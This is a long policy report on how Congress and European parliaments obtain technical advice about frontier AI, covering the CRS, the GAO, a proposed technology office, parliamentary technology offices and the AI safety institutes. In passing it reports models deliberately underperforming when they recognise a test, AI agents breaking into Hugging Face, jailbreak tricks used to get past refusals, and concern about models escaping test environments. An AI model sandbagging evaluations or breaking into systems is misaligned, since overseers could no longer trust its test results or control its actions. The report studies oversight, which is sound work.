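The Congressional Research Service answers questions from any member or committee and publishes background reports on subjects before Congress. It is fast and trusted. The Brennan Center cites a study in which even the most ideological congressional staff trusted Congress's support agencies twice as much as outside sources that shared their politics. But the service had only 609 employees in 2015 to cover every policy area, and it no longer lends its experts to committees.

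Part of the $1.6 million that the service requested in June 2026 was for an AI model, and most of its other AI work has also involved using the technology. According to Citizen Portal, Karen Donfried told members that her colleagues had built five data models, for uses including health insurance prices and student loans. They also had a tool that sorts public comments on proposed rules into positive, neutral and negative.

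These tools could free staff for harder questions, and analysts who use AI every day will understand it better. But a model that sorts comments doesn't help a senator judge an alignment evaluation. A committee preparing to question OpenAI needs an analyst who already knows the subject, and $1.6 million wouldn't pay for many.

Congress could fix one cause of the service's delays without buying an AI model. First Branch Forecast's *Mix and Match* complains that the service's staff sometimes wait for the official printed version of a document that a committee has already published, which can delay work by hours or even weeks.

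### The attempt to halve the GAO

The House Appropriations Committee's *Legislative Branch Appropriations Bill, 2026* (2025), which went to the full House on 30 June, proposed cutting the GAO's budget by $396.5 million, or 49 percent. Gene Dodaro, who then led the GAO, warned that it would lose 63 percent of its staff and would have to stop the studies that committees had requested, end all technical assistance to Congress and spend less on its science and technology work. CSRL's *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress underscore the need* said about 2,200 jobs were at risk and technology assessment might disappear.

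Congress did not make the proposed cut to GAO's budget. It settled its own budget for 2026 in the deal that ended a 43-day government shutdown, according to FedScoop. GAO's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) asked for $860 million, 5.9 percent more than the agency received for 2026. That puts GAO's 2026 budget at about $812 million, roughly what it had before the cut was proposed.

The same money pays for fewer people as wages and prices rise. Even if Congress granted the GAO's full budget request for 2027, the agency would have 3,210 staff, 10.2 percent fewer than at the end of the 2024 fiscal year. The GAO told Duffany in 2025 that it would keep its technology team, but didn't say how big the team would be.

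The GAO's escape from a deep cut fits the theory that the old office closed because it had few users. The GAO regularly works for the chairs or senior minority members of more than 90 percent of standing committees, so the cut would have affected many powerful members. This is only one case, and the Senate might have rejected such a deep cut anyway. Still, it suggests that technology advisers are safer inside a large agency that members rely on, even if they have to fit in with auditors.

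### The 2019 review of Congress's technical advice

Congress paid for a review of whether the replacements were enough in 2019. The National Academy of Public Administration, a nonprofit that helps governments with management problems, interviewed more than 100 people for it. The academy's five-person panel, which included McCord, concluded that Congress's resources for science and technology were not sufficient.

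The panel found gaps in four kinds of help: personal advice from experts, introductions to leading researchers, short- and medium-term reports, and early warning of new technologies. AIP reported that interviewees wanted a standing list of experts, because each office kept its own contacts. A committee with such a list might find it easier to invite someone like Painter or Hobbhahn, who understands AI testing but doesn't work for a frontier developer.

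The panel recommended expanding the GAO's technology team, keeping it as separate as possible from the auditors, and having the Congressional Research Service give quick advice more often. It also wanted Congress to appoint a science and technology adviser with a small office. The adviser would coordinate the agencies, report every year on emerging technologies and help committees recruit specialists. Congress put more money into the two existing agencies but never appointed the adviser, according to *Prepared Remarks for Representative Mark Takano* (2024).

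The review didn't recommend bringing back the Office of Technology Assessment. McCord told the House hearing that Congress had chosen not to do so for 25 years, which made him doubt that it would support the office for long. He said the panel had assessed the option, but according to the Congressional Research Service's history, the academy said it had not. His argument was mostly about what Congress would fund, so it gives opponents of a new office little support for claiming that the office would do poor work.

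In July 2026 the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), which Congress created, published a draft bill to set up almost exactly the adviser's office the panel had proposed. NSCEB's *Tech CONNECT Act fact sheet* (2026) describes the office as a central, nonpartisan hub for science and technology resources. Its staff could tell a committee whom to call about model evaluations, but might not be able to analyse the evaluations themselves.

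### The proposed Congressional Office of Technology

Congress never repealed the 1972 law that created the office, so it could reopen the office just by funding it. The House included $6 million for this in its 2020 budget bill, but the final version left the money out. Representative Mark Takano of California and several colleagues have repeatedly proposed funding and modernising the office. Their 2019 bill had fifty Democratic co-sponsors and one Republican, while the 2023 version had eleven co-sponsors, all Democrats.

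Takano introduced the latest version, H.R. 10946, on 29 October 2026 with three other Democrats and one Republican, Jay Obernolte. Obernolte, who had released the long draft law on frontier models that June, gives the bill a sponsor in the majority party. Rep. Don Beyer's *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026) quotes Takano as saying Congress "cannot continue flying blind into the future".

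The proposed Congressional Office of Technology would have to answer questions within two weeks (Will, 2026, *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway*). Scientists and engineers could join its staff for up to a year while on leave from universities, companies or research groups. The office would also coordinate with the GAO and the Congressional Research Service to avoid duplicating their work. The bill doesn't specify how much money the office would get.

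The two-week deadline is new. The bill's predecessor, the House of Representatives' *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act* (2023), called only for information "as expeditiously, effectively, and efficiently as possible". The deadline presumably covers short answers, not full studies. The Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Supports the Congressional Office of Technology Improvement and Enhancement Act* describes both a fast track for urgent questions and longer assessments.

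The 2023 bill included changes meant to help the new office avoid the old one's fate. Any member could have requested a study, and the staff could have briefed members or helped them draft legislation without waiting for the board. The office would have tried to do the same number of studies for each party. These changes address the complaints about speed and narrow use, but 535 members could send more questions than a small office can answer well.

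Staff on temporary leave from their employers would bring current knowledge of AI, which permanent civil servants can quickly lose. But an engineer on leave from OpenAI would have to help Congress scrutinise a company they planned to return to, so the office would need to keep them away from questions about OpenAI and perhaps its competitors.

On 2 November, a few days after Takano introduced the bill, Will reported that Congress had about two months left on its calendar to pass it. If the bill doesn't pass before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

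### What would an office cost?

Supporters have repeatedly requested $6 million "to begin rebuilding the office", as Takano's 2024 request put it, not to pay for a full replacement. The office's 1995 budget would be about $42 million in today's prices. In 2019 McCord suggested that Congress might ideally want 500 or 1,000 people working on science and technology, but doubted that it would pay for them.

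The GAO's 2027 request gives a rough idea of what such sums would buy. The GAO planned to support 3,210 staff with $910 million, including $50 million from other receipts. That is about $283,000 per person, including buildings and computers.

| Office | Yearly cost | Staff at the GAO's average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up request | $6 million | About 21 |
| The old office's 1995 budget in today's prices | About $42 million | About 148 |
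| A much larger office | $100 million | About 350 |
| The lower of McCord's two figures | About $142 million | 500 |

These are rough figures, and people who understand frontier models may cost more to employ than the average auditor. But the figures show that people in this debate are partly arguing about different kinds of institution. A staff of 21 could brief members and help prepare hearings but would struggle to cover AI, fusion energy and biotechnology in depth, while an office of 350 could have a whole division for AI.

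Even $100 million would be only about an eighth of the GAO's 2026 budget. Posey objected in 2019 that voters in his district would need a very good reason to fund an agency that had failed before and whose job others were now doing. So supporters would probably do better to name something specific that the new office could do and the GAO's team can't.

### Could such an office help prepare a hearing at short notice?

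A two-week deadline would be fast enough for some AI hearings but not others. It would have been too slow for the Senate Commerce hearing held the week after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face breach. But Hawley's subcommittee met about a month after the detailed accounts of the breach came out, so its staff could have sent the office a question, read the answer and had time to ask follow-up questions.

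Kokotajlo's statement about the models' alignment scores is an example. Before the hearing, the office could have found the scores in OpenAI's published documents, explained what the tests measure and listed what the company had left out. Senators would then have had a precise question for OpenAI to answer in writing, even without Altman present. A two-page note would have been enough, and the old office's panels, workshops and outside review would only have delayed it.

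The office could also help with draft laws. Kate Kohn's *I Want My OTA* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) describes a bill that AI companies' lobbyists were circulating in Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. A technical adviser could tell members whether any existing test can show such a risk before a model is released. If none can, the government might never be able to block a model under the bill.

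All of this would narrow the expertise gap, but the office's access to evidence would depend on its legal powers. The 1972 law requires federal agencies to give the office information when it asks. It also lets the board subpoena witnesses and documents by majority vote, which would require votes from both parties if the board were evenly split. But it bans the office from running laboratories or test facilities, so the office might not be allowed to test models itself. The 2023 bill would have left all three rules in place. If the new office kept them, it could in principle get records from an AI company, but probably not within two weeks.

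Good advice can also come in time and make little difference. Between 2005 and 2011 Congress spent nearly $1 billion on a virtual border fence, a system of sensors, radars and cameras that didn't work properly. Boeing, which built it, had told members in 2007 that it would use "proven technology", and the Brennan Center says Congress evidently relied on that. GAO auditors, who work for Congress, told a House hearing the same year that the first section was behind schedule and had software problems, but Congress kept funding the project for several more years.

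Laura Manley, who studied Congress's technical advice at Harvard, said at the 2019 hearing that members' offices and committees need their own technical staff to evaluate what experts tell them, especially when experts disagree. McCord added that no organisation could give members more time in the day. A committee preparing for a hearing at short notice might therefore get more from one aide who understands evaluations and attends every preparation meeting than from a larger office that sends a memo.

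Committees don't have to wait for H.R. 10946. Before its next hearing, any committee could ask the Congressional Research Service or the GAO's technology team for two pages on a company's latest system card, with a list of claims that members could test. If the answers came late or were too shallow, the bill's sponsors would have a much better argument for the new office.

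## How do technology offices in other parliaments work?

When Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, four European legislatures had already followed its example. France set up an office in 1983, the European Parliament in 1987, Britain in 1989 and Germany in 1990. All four offices still provide technology assessments, but they are small. Germany's costs a few million euros a year, and the British and European Parliament offices have a few dozen staff at most, far fewer than the GAO's technology team.

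The offices differ mainly in who chooses the subjects, who writes the reports, and whether politicians can block publication. These differences affect how soon a committee gets advice about a new AI system and how much it can trust that advice.

### Who chooses the subjects and who writes the reports?

Staff at Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) choose the subjects and write the briefings. According to POST's *Editorial policy*, the authors and the head of the office decide what to cover, taking account of parliamentary business and members' questions and sometimes consulting POST's board or colleagues elsewhere in Parliament. Authors read the published research, often interview people from universities, industry, government and charities, and may ask experts to review the draft. They usually produce a POSTnote, a briefing of about four pages.

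POST mainly serves the select committees of both Houses. A committee can suggest a subject, but the office makes the final choice. It also decides what each briefing includes, so no party can hold back a briefing because it dislikes the findings.

Germany's Bundestag pays a research institute to assess technology for it. The Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag (TAB) has been part of what is now the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology since 1990, under a contract with the parliament, according to TAB's *Technikfolgen abschätzen für Parlament und Gesellschaft* (2025). The Bundestag placed the office outside the parliamentary administration to use existing expertise, keep the arrangement flexible and reduce the risk of party interference, according to a Bundestag handbook (2025).

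Members control the agenda. Party groups and committees propose subjects, and a small group with one member from each party group prepares the research committee's decisions by consensus. The committee then agrees a budget and deadline for each study with TAB's director. TAB reported that in spring 2026 members put forward about 50 proposals, from which the committee approved three full projects and nine shorter studies.

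A consensus rule could let one party keep an awkward subject off the list. It doesn't seem to have limited the programme to safe subjects, since the new one includes military uses of civilian research. But people outside the group can't see which proposals were rejected because a party objected.

France's office is the most unusual, because members of parliament write the reports themselves. The Parliamentary Office for the Evaluation of Scientific and Technological Choices (OPECST) has 18 deputies, 18 senators, a small staff and a council of scientists that advises them. Studies begin at the request of others in parliament or on the office's own initiative. Two or three members from different parties then hold hearings, draft the report and present it to their colleagues, who vote on whether to publish it.

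The European Parliament's Panel for the Future of Science and Technology, still known by its older initials STOA, combines features of the other offices. Any member or committee can propose a study, and a panel of members decides which to pursue. A small secretariat manages the projects, but outside researchers write most of the longer studies. The Karlsruhe institute that runs TAB has long led one of these research groups, so the European Parliament and the Bundestag partly depend on the same experts.

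### When members vote on the science

A vote on 30 April 2026 exposed the main weakness of the French design. In September 2025, the chair of the National Assembly's economic affairs committee had asked OPECST to study a group of insecticides. In practice this meant acetamiprid, which France bans and the rest of the European Union allows. The subject was already political because a senator had introduced a bill to permit a similar substance on sugar beet seed.

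Emeric Salmon, a deputy from the far-right National Rally, and Michaël Weber, a Socialist senator, wrote a four-page note based on about 80 studies. Weber told colleagues that he and Salmon had disagreed seriously about only one sentence. Other members objected to the note's tone or wanted more hearings first. According to OPECST's official record, *Compte rendu n° 223* (2026), the members split six to six, so the note failed and the office cancelled that afternoon's press conference. The committee had asked for the note seven months earlier.

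Senator Stéphane Piednoir, who chairs the office, gave a scientific reason for wanting changes. The note reported traces of the insecticide in fields, water and air without giving the amounts, and Piednoir pointed out that toxicity depends on the dose. Weber replied that the 14 pages of endnotes were full of figures. Both points were fair, but a member who dislikes a note's political consequences can always find something in it to improve, and outsiders can't easily tell whether the scientific or the political objection decided the vote.

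A note on whether an AI company had kept its safety commitments could fail in the same way, particularly if the company was French. POST doesn't face this risk because it publishes without a vote of members.

One advantage of the French design is that some members learn a great deal, whereas a POSTnote narrows the expertise gap only for the members and staff who read it. Alexandre Sabatou and Corinne Narassiguin, who had helped write the office's main report on AI, led its public hearing on the subject in April 2026. They had spent more than a year on AI by the time the report came out, so they could compare witnesses' testimony with what earlier witnesses had predicted.

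### How long did a study of ChatGPT take?

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and the three national offices all went on to explain the technology to their parliaments.

| Office | How the work began | When it came out | Time since ChatGPT's release |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAB | The Bundestag commissioned it in early 2023 | April 2023 | About 5 months |
| POST | The office chose the subject | December 2023 and January 2024 | About 13 months |
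| OPECST | Both chambers requested it in July 2023 | November 2024 | 24 months |

TAB was quick partly because its study had a limited scope. According to *Generative AI and parliamentary TA* (Riousset, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025), the study explained how language models work, their possible uses, especially in education and research, and their limits and possible harms. TAB presented it to the research committee that April. POST published an explainer first and then a separate briefing on the policy questions.

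The French report took 16 months from request to publication. The governing bodies of both chambers requested it jointly, a rare procedure that marked the office's fortieth anniversary (OPECST, 2024). In the report, *Les nouveaux développements de l’intelligence artificielle*, Sabatou, Chaize and Narassiguin (2024) tried both to take stock of the technology and to anticipate where it was going, a much larger task than TAB's. The early election of summer 2024, which changed the membership of the National Assembly, probably also slowed the work.

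The French office's full report came too late to help French members shape the EU's AI Act, though it could still help them apply the law. European negotiators agreed the Act's main terms in December 2023, and it took effect the following August, before the report came out. TAB's study was available to German members during the negotiations. POST published its explainer in the month they ended, though Britain had already left the EU.

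In April 2026, 17 months after publication, Narassiguin told colleagues that parts of the report were obsolete, so it had stayed fully up to date for only slightly longer than it took to write. OPECST responded by holding a single public hearing and adopting conclusions four weeks later, which is much closer to the pace a legislature needs.

The other offices have also added faster formats. POST now publishes "rapid responses" alongside its POSTnotes, and its list of research shows that they made up nine of the 15 items it published between 11 May and 16 July 2026. TAB began publishing compact studies in 2024 and also writes short briefs on emerging trends. Short documents still go out of date, and POST doesn't normally update its briefings after publication. A member who finds a two-year-old note on language models has to know that newer models have replaced the ones it describes.

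### What have the offices published on frontier AI safety?

The offices have published much about AI but little about whether the most capable models are safe. In 2024 and 2025, TAB completed eight full projects and six shorter ones. The two closest to that subject dealt with deepfakes and the use of staff data in public administration, according to TAB's activity report (2026). Studies of AI in education and electricity grids were still under way.

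POST's list for late spring and early summer 2026 is similar. Two of the 15 items were clearly about AI. One was on how accurately software can estimate a person's age from a photograph, and the other was on how AI could help essential services withstand cyberattacks. The second touches on frontier models, since attackers also use them, but it is about protecting the services, not how well developers test their products. The list covers only ten weeks, and POST may have covered frontier safety at other times.

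The House of Lords Library, which writes background papers for debates and questions, prepared the briefing for a member's question about how the government would keep advanced AI "safe and controllable". The question cited a warning from the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, about autonomous systems that might evade human control. A parliament's library, as well as its technology office, can therefore explain such a risk, and the library may be quicker because it works to the date of the debate.

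TAB's new programme includes a study of the potential and risks of AI agents, which the research committee approved on 24 June 2026. Four weeks later, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The study is timely, but TAB will carry out its new projects in sequence until the end of 2027, so members could wait more than a year for the results. The Austrian parliament has had a six-page briefing on agents since May 2025, which the Austrian Academy of Sciences produced with the Karlsruhe institute. ÖAW-ITA's *KI-Agenten* (2025) explains that agents can pursue goals without close human supervision.

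These offices share their work through the European Parliamentary Technology Assessment network (EPTA), which had 14 full members and 11 associates in 2024. That October, 19 of them contributed to EPTA's *Artificial Intelligence and Democracy* (2024). The report covers election campaigns, the use of AI by parliaments and public services, and democratic control of the technology. According to its summary, researchers struggle to predict what AI models can do now or will do later. But most of the report's examples concern deepfakes, chatbots in job centres and rules for civil servants.

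The French hearing of 2 April 2026 came closest to discussing frontier safety, according to OPECST's *Compte rendu n° 222* (2026). Arthur Grimonpont of CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, told members that the most advanced models can recognise a test and deliberately do badly if they judge that a high score would hurt their chances of release. Researchers had observed this, at least in experiments. If it happens in a developer's own tests, a reassuring result may mean only that the model hid its abilities.

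No one followed this up. Narassiguin acknowledged that people had neglected existential risks in favour of more immediate ones, then asked the panel how France and Europe could become less dependent on foreign technology. Later questions were about the environment and employees' unauthorised use of chatbots. Neither panel included a developer of a leading model, so members couldn't have asked one how it checks for this behaviour, but they could have asked Grimonpont which models had done it and how often.

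The office's members unanimously adopted seven recommendations, which call for more research, models that use less energy, better training and strict application of existing French and European law. None concerns testing frontier models. Daniel Andler, a philosopher on the office's scientific council, had warned at the end of the hearing that everyone who took part was interested in AI and in favour of developing it. He was worried that AI's effects on society would be neglected, but a panel made up of such people is also unlikely to spend long on whether to trust developers' tests.

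One reason for the gap is that TAB and OPECST mostly study what members ask for, and members in Berlin and Paris have more immediate questions about jobs, schools, energy and dependence on American companies. Another is that governments have given the job to other bodies. Jean-Frédéric Gerbeau of Inria, France's national computing research institute, told OPECST that how to evaluate models and their safety was still a very open question, and that it was now a matter for Inésia, the government's AI safety institute. This division of labour is sensible if the institute tells parliament what it finds.

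### Do members use the reports?

The best figures on which committees handle these offices' reports come from Germany. In the Bundestag, one committee takes the lead on each report and others may give their views. The research committee, which oversees TAB, led on 26 of 53 reports from 1991 to 2009, but on only 13 of 37 from 2010 to March 2022, when the economics, health and environment committees led on many of the rest. The committee for digital policy gave its views on 12 reports in the later period but never led on one.

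TAB's work has clearly spread beyond the committee that commissions it, which the Office of Technology Assessment found harder to achieve. But the Bundestag refers TAB's reports to committees largely as a matter of procedure, so a committee discussion doesn't prove that members wanted the report or changed their minds after reading it. TAB also reports growing traffic to its website, though most visitors are presumably not members of the Bundestag.

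Every month, TAB meets the members who oversee it, which should help it notice when a study has stopped being useful. But these meetings include only one member from each party group, and a member of the interior or defence committee may never take part.

Evidence about POST is harder to find because its staff do much of their work for committees in private. An adviser who suggests three questions to a committee clerk the day before a hearing may influence it more than a published note does, but the transcript doesn't show where the questions came from. Counting citations in committee reports would be easier, but it would miss this kind of help and include notes that someone cited without using.

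At POST's request, Vicky Ward of the University of St Andrews and Mark Monaghan of Loughborough University studied how parliaments around the world obtain research evidence and made an interactive map of the results. EPTA describes much of the activity on the map as previously overlooked, which helps correct the idea that only a few rich countries do this. But a map of services can't show how much members use them.

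A better test would be to follow a single piece of advice. Researchers could list the limitations described in TAB's ChatGPT study and check whether members who attended the presentation raised them in later debates on the AI Act more often than colleagues who hadn't. They would have to account for attendees probably being more interested to begin with. Nobody seems to have done this for any of the four offices' work on AI.

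### Can these offices check a claim when the evidence is unpublished?

Technology offices mostly summarise published research, but much of the evidence for a developer's safety claim is unpublished. POST can interview a company's engineers and TAB can pay outside experts, but neither can make a company hand over its test logs, and interviews reveal only what the company is willing to share. OPECST is a partial exception. French law allows its members to request the powers of a parliamentary inquiry if they meet obstacles, though these powers would be hard to use against a company in San Francisco.

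The critics are right about the access gap. But members often don't know which of a company's claims have published evidence behind them, and an office can find that out. In December 2025, for example, no House member asked Google how often its automated attacks on its own Gemini model succeed. Google researchers had published a paper that May with success rates for such attacks on earlier versions of Gemini. An adviser who found it could have suggested asking whether the rates had fallen since, and who outside Google had seen the new figures.

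Piednoir's complaint about the insecticide note also applies to claims about AI safeguards. Reporting that safeguards exist without giving a failure rate is like reporting that a substance is present without giving the amount. Staff who routinely read technical papers are good at noticing when such numbers are missing.

A claim without published support may still be true, and when a company has just released a model, outsiders have published almost nothing about it. An office that marked every unsupported claim would mark nearly all of the company's claims, which wouldn't help a member with only five minutes to read. Its staff would have to judge which gaps matter most, and for that they need colleagues who have run evaluations themselves. TAB added a data scientist in February 2025, but did so to support its own experiments with AI tools, according to Riousset and colleagues.

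The other difficulty is that developers write much of the published evidence. If a briefing summarises a system card without comment, readers could mistake the company's statement for parliament's own finding. Impartial offices can avoid this with the careful wording they already use. If a note had labelled Anthropic's figures on the spying campaign as the company's own estimates, Josh Brecheen might not have repeated one as fact at the same House hearing.

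## What can AI safety institutes and outside evaluators tell a legislature?

An adviser in a parliamentary technology office can notice that a company has published no failure rate for a safeguard, but only someone with access to the model can measure that rate. A few government bodies and research groups sometimes have that access. They test models before release or, after something has gone wrong, read the records of what AI agents did.

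AI safety institutes are government bodies, and the two most involved with frontier models are British and American. Both are part of the executive and work for ministers or the president, so a legislature learns what they found only if the government passes it on. Developers also control how much the institutes can find out.

### What do the British and American institutes do?

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and the US government followed within a few months. Both institutes have since changed their names. Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced in Munich on 14 February 2025 that the British one would become the AI Security Institute. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) told the chair of the Commons science committee by letter that the new name suited the institute's focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child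 sexual abuse. Ministers could redirect the institute without new legislation because no statute had established it.

The American body became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In autumn 2026 the government renamed it again, using "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre tests models for national security risks, particularly in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons, assesses foreign models, and acts as the industry's main contact in government. It is also supposed to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. A legislator might reasonably ask whether one small office can both examine American companies and promote their interests.

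Both institutes rely on voluntary agreements to test models that developers keep on their own servers. In May 2026 the US centre announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models (NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). Developers often give it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so testers can see what the model could do for someone who got past its refusals. But these tests don't show how often the safeguards fail in the public version, which a committee would also need to know to judge the risk.

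The British institute had almost six times the US centre's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026). The US centre had about $15 million for the year, including half of a two-year loan, so the British budget would be a little under $90 million. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, excludes the loan and puts the US budget at about an eighth of the British one, which implies a British budget of roughly $80 million.

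Britain also exempted its institute from the usual civil service pay limits, and in 2025 the institute advertised technical jobs at up to £145,000. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told a House committee in July 2026 that the US centre struggles to recruit because experts in testing can easily earn more in the private sector.

Even within the US government, officials don't have to follow the centre's advice. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, and many people in Washington think highly of its staff. The centre seems to have tested Anthropic's Mythos model days before the Commerce Department forced the company to withdraw it in June 2026. According to Transformer, the test had little influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle between the president's advisers. A senator would probably have been wrong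 to assume that the government had acted on its own testers' findings.

### How do their findings reach legislators?

The simplest way for evaluators to inform a legislature is to publish reports. In autumn 2025 the US centre reported on models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. It found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models, when testers used a common trick to get past refusals. Representative Jay Obernolte praised the report when opening a House hearing the following January (Obernolte).

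However, the centre's recent public reports have mostly been about Chinese models that anyone can download, which it could test without a company's permission. They include an assessment of GLM-5.2, which came out in June 2026, and a joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 the next month. The two institutes also published joint reports on a Claude model and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. If the centre still mostly tests unreleased American models, Congress now learns less about the companies it is most likely to regulate than about Chinese developers.

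Some findings reach the public in the developers' system cards. Transformer notes that the cards for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the US centre. This suggests that the British testers find more, though the centre may have found problems that it reported privately or classified. The cards give only the company's summary of each finding, so a legislator would do well to ask the institute whether that summary is complete.

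In Britain, members can question ministers about the institute. When asked about the risks of AI on 14 January 2026, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, pointed to the institute's recent assessment of the evidence, presumably its Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025 (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*). In the Commons on 20 May, he named the institute first among three things the government was doing to get AI developed responsibly (Westminster Brief).

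Ministers can also avoid a hard question by describing the institute's work. In April a member asked about the merits of requiring independent safety assessments before anyone develops AI with dangerous offensive capabilities. Narayan replied that the vast majority of AI should be regulated at the point of use, and that the institute's role was to build evidence for the government. An answer of 5 March similarly describes how the institute works with companies and the national security community (Narayan).

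A better question, from 18 March, was how the institute receives systematic information about AI incidents in critical national infrastructure, such as power and water. Narayan was the minister responsible for answering. The answer matters because an institute that hears of incidents only when a company chooses to report them can't tell Parliament how common they are. Members could be just as specific about models, asking whether the institute tested a named model before release, for how long, and whether the developer fixed any problems the institute found.

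### Have the institutes given evidence to committees?

It is hard to find a public hearing in 2025 or 2026 where an official from either institute testified, though there may have been some, since a single witness on a long panel is easy to miss. In several sessions where members might have expected to hear from the institutes, someone more senior spoke instead.

Kratsios was the witness at the January 2026 House hearing where Obernolte praised the DeepSeek report. GovExec's *Democrats question White House tech lead* (2026) reports that Democrats asked whether staff losses across the government would damage the administration's AI plans. They also criticised the administration's campaign against state and foreign AI rules (Lima-Strong). Members heard from the person in charge of the government's AI policy, but not from anyone who had run a test.

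Kratsios testified again on 22 July, the day after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Obernolte asked whether the centre had enough resources, and Kratsios said it "can certainly benefit from more resources". Obernolte thought it would eventually need close to $100 million a year, ten times its appropriation, and cited the breach as a reason. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports the exchange in detail. The answer was useful for setting a budget. Members might have learned how much the existing money was buying if they had asked whether the centre had tested the models involved in the breach, and what it had concluded.

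In Britain, Narayan was the only witness at the 25 February 2026 session on AI regulation held by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights (Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026)). A week later the Lords science committee questioned the technology secretary, the science minister and the department's top civil servant (Science and Technology Committee's *Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026)). All of them could speak for the department that then ran the institute, but none of them worked as a model tester.

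In July 2026, the Commons Business and Trade Committee asked to meet the institute as part of an inquiry into AI and the future of work. On 7 September its chair, Liam Byrne, complained to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, that nobody had confirmed the request for almost two months. The institute had then proposed a date in the recess for party conferences, when members would be away. Byrne (2026) wrote in *Business and Trade Committee meeting* that this was "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament".

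This may just have been bad summer scheduling, and one letter isn't enough to conclude that the institute avoids Parliament. But the case shows how little a committee can do when an institute is slow to reply. POST, by contrast, exists to serve Parliament, so it has good reason to answer a committee clerk the same day.

Even when officials appear, they aren't free to say whatever they think. British government guidance tells civil servants that they give evidence to select committees on behalf of ministers and under their directions. In Washington, the White House budget office normally reviews an agency's testimony before it goes to Congress. These rules make sense for questions about policy, because elected politicians should answer for policy and a scientist shouldn't have to defend a minister's decision. They suit questions about facts less well. A committee could ask a minister whether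 a risk is acceptable and, in the same session, ask the scientist who ran the test what the model did.

### What happens when the government stops publishing?

In June 2026 the Trump administration told the US centre to pause its public reports while officials carried out a new executive order on AI, according to a Wall Street Journal story that Gizmodo summarises. Officials worried that people could use advanced models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. That risk is a serious reason to withhold some details, because a full account of what a model can do might help an attacker choose a tool, but it is a weaker reason to withhold findings on whether a company's safeguards worked.

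The order, signed on 2 June, also told the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The head of the National Security Agency decides when to share the results with developers and researchers. Members of Congress can receive classified briefings, but they can't quote the briefings when questioning a company in public, and aides without a security clearance can't help them prepare.

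Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, asked the administration on 30 June to let the centre publish again "to the extent possible". He argued that published findings help other researchers and that the centre had usefully exposed weaknesses in Chinese models (*Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). In August, Khanna (2026), a Democrat, asked the Commerce Department to explain the halt in publishing and the loss of two of the centre's leaders. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, had left after four days in April, and Chris Fall had resigned in July after about three months.

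The GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 assessments both came out after the order, so the halt wasn't total. Khanna complained more narrowly that the centre no longer published its findings on Chinese models' propaganda and censorship, although it was supposed to study them under the administration's own AI plan. But by 8 November, the Associated Press was reporting that the centre had stopped publishing its research and still had no permanent leader. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally.

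Critics fear that the White House could alter or withhold findings that embarrass the industry. Others think that being closer to the president might bring the centre more money and attention. Both could happen, but only the first would affect whether Congress can trust what it hears. If the centre gained staff but had no freedom to publish, it would learn more about frontier models without telling legislators any more than it does now.

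The rules of the government's testing programme are secret too. The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but hadn't released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The non-profit Protect Democracy sued under the Freedom of Information Act, and the two sides reached an agreement that month. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration then declined to produce the key documents.

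Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that the government listed 30 records, 60 pages in all, and withheld every page. The records include a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", which officials withheld under exemptions for classified information, information protected by other laws, and privileged or internal government papers. Protect Democracy had also asked who the framework's "trusted partners" are and what legal authority it rests on. Without the framework, a legislator can't tell what a company means when it says that the government tested its model.

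Congress has a better claim to these pages than the public does. The Freedom of Information Act gives agencies no authority to withhold information from Congress, so a committee could ask for all 60 pages and review any classified part in private. Agencies generally treat a request from an individual member like one from the public, so the request would need the support of the majority party, which controls the committees.

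Members of both parties want more testing. In October, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds urged the administration to test models more rigorously, including for their ability to escape test environments (Johnson (2026), in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*). In June, the House science committee had voted unanimously for Obernolte's bill to put the centre into law and authorise $20 million a year for it, according to Roll Call (2026). The bill would require a director within three months and would send Congress any official study of the centre's future (House Science Committee (2026)). A permanent legal basis would make it harder for a president to close the centre. If legislators want the centre's findings, the law would also need to require it to report them.

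### Can the European Parliament use the EU's AI Office?

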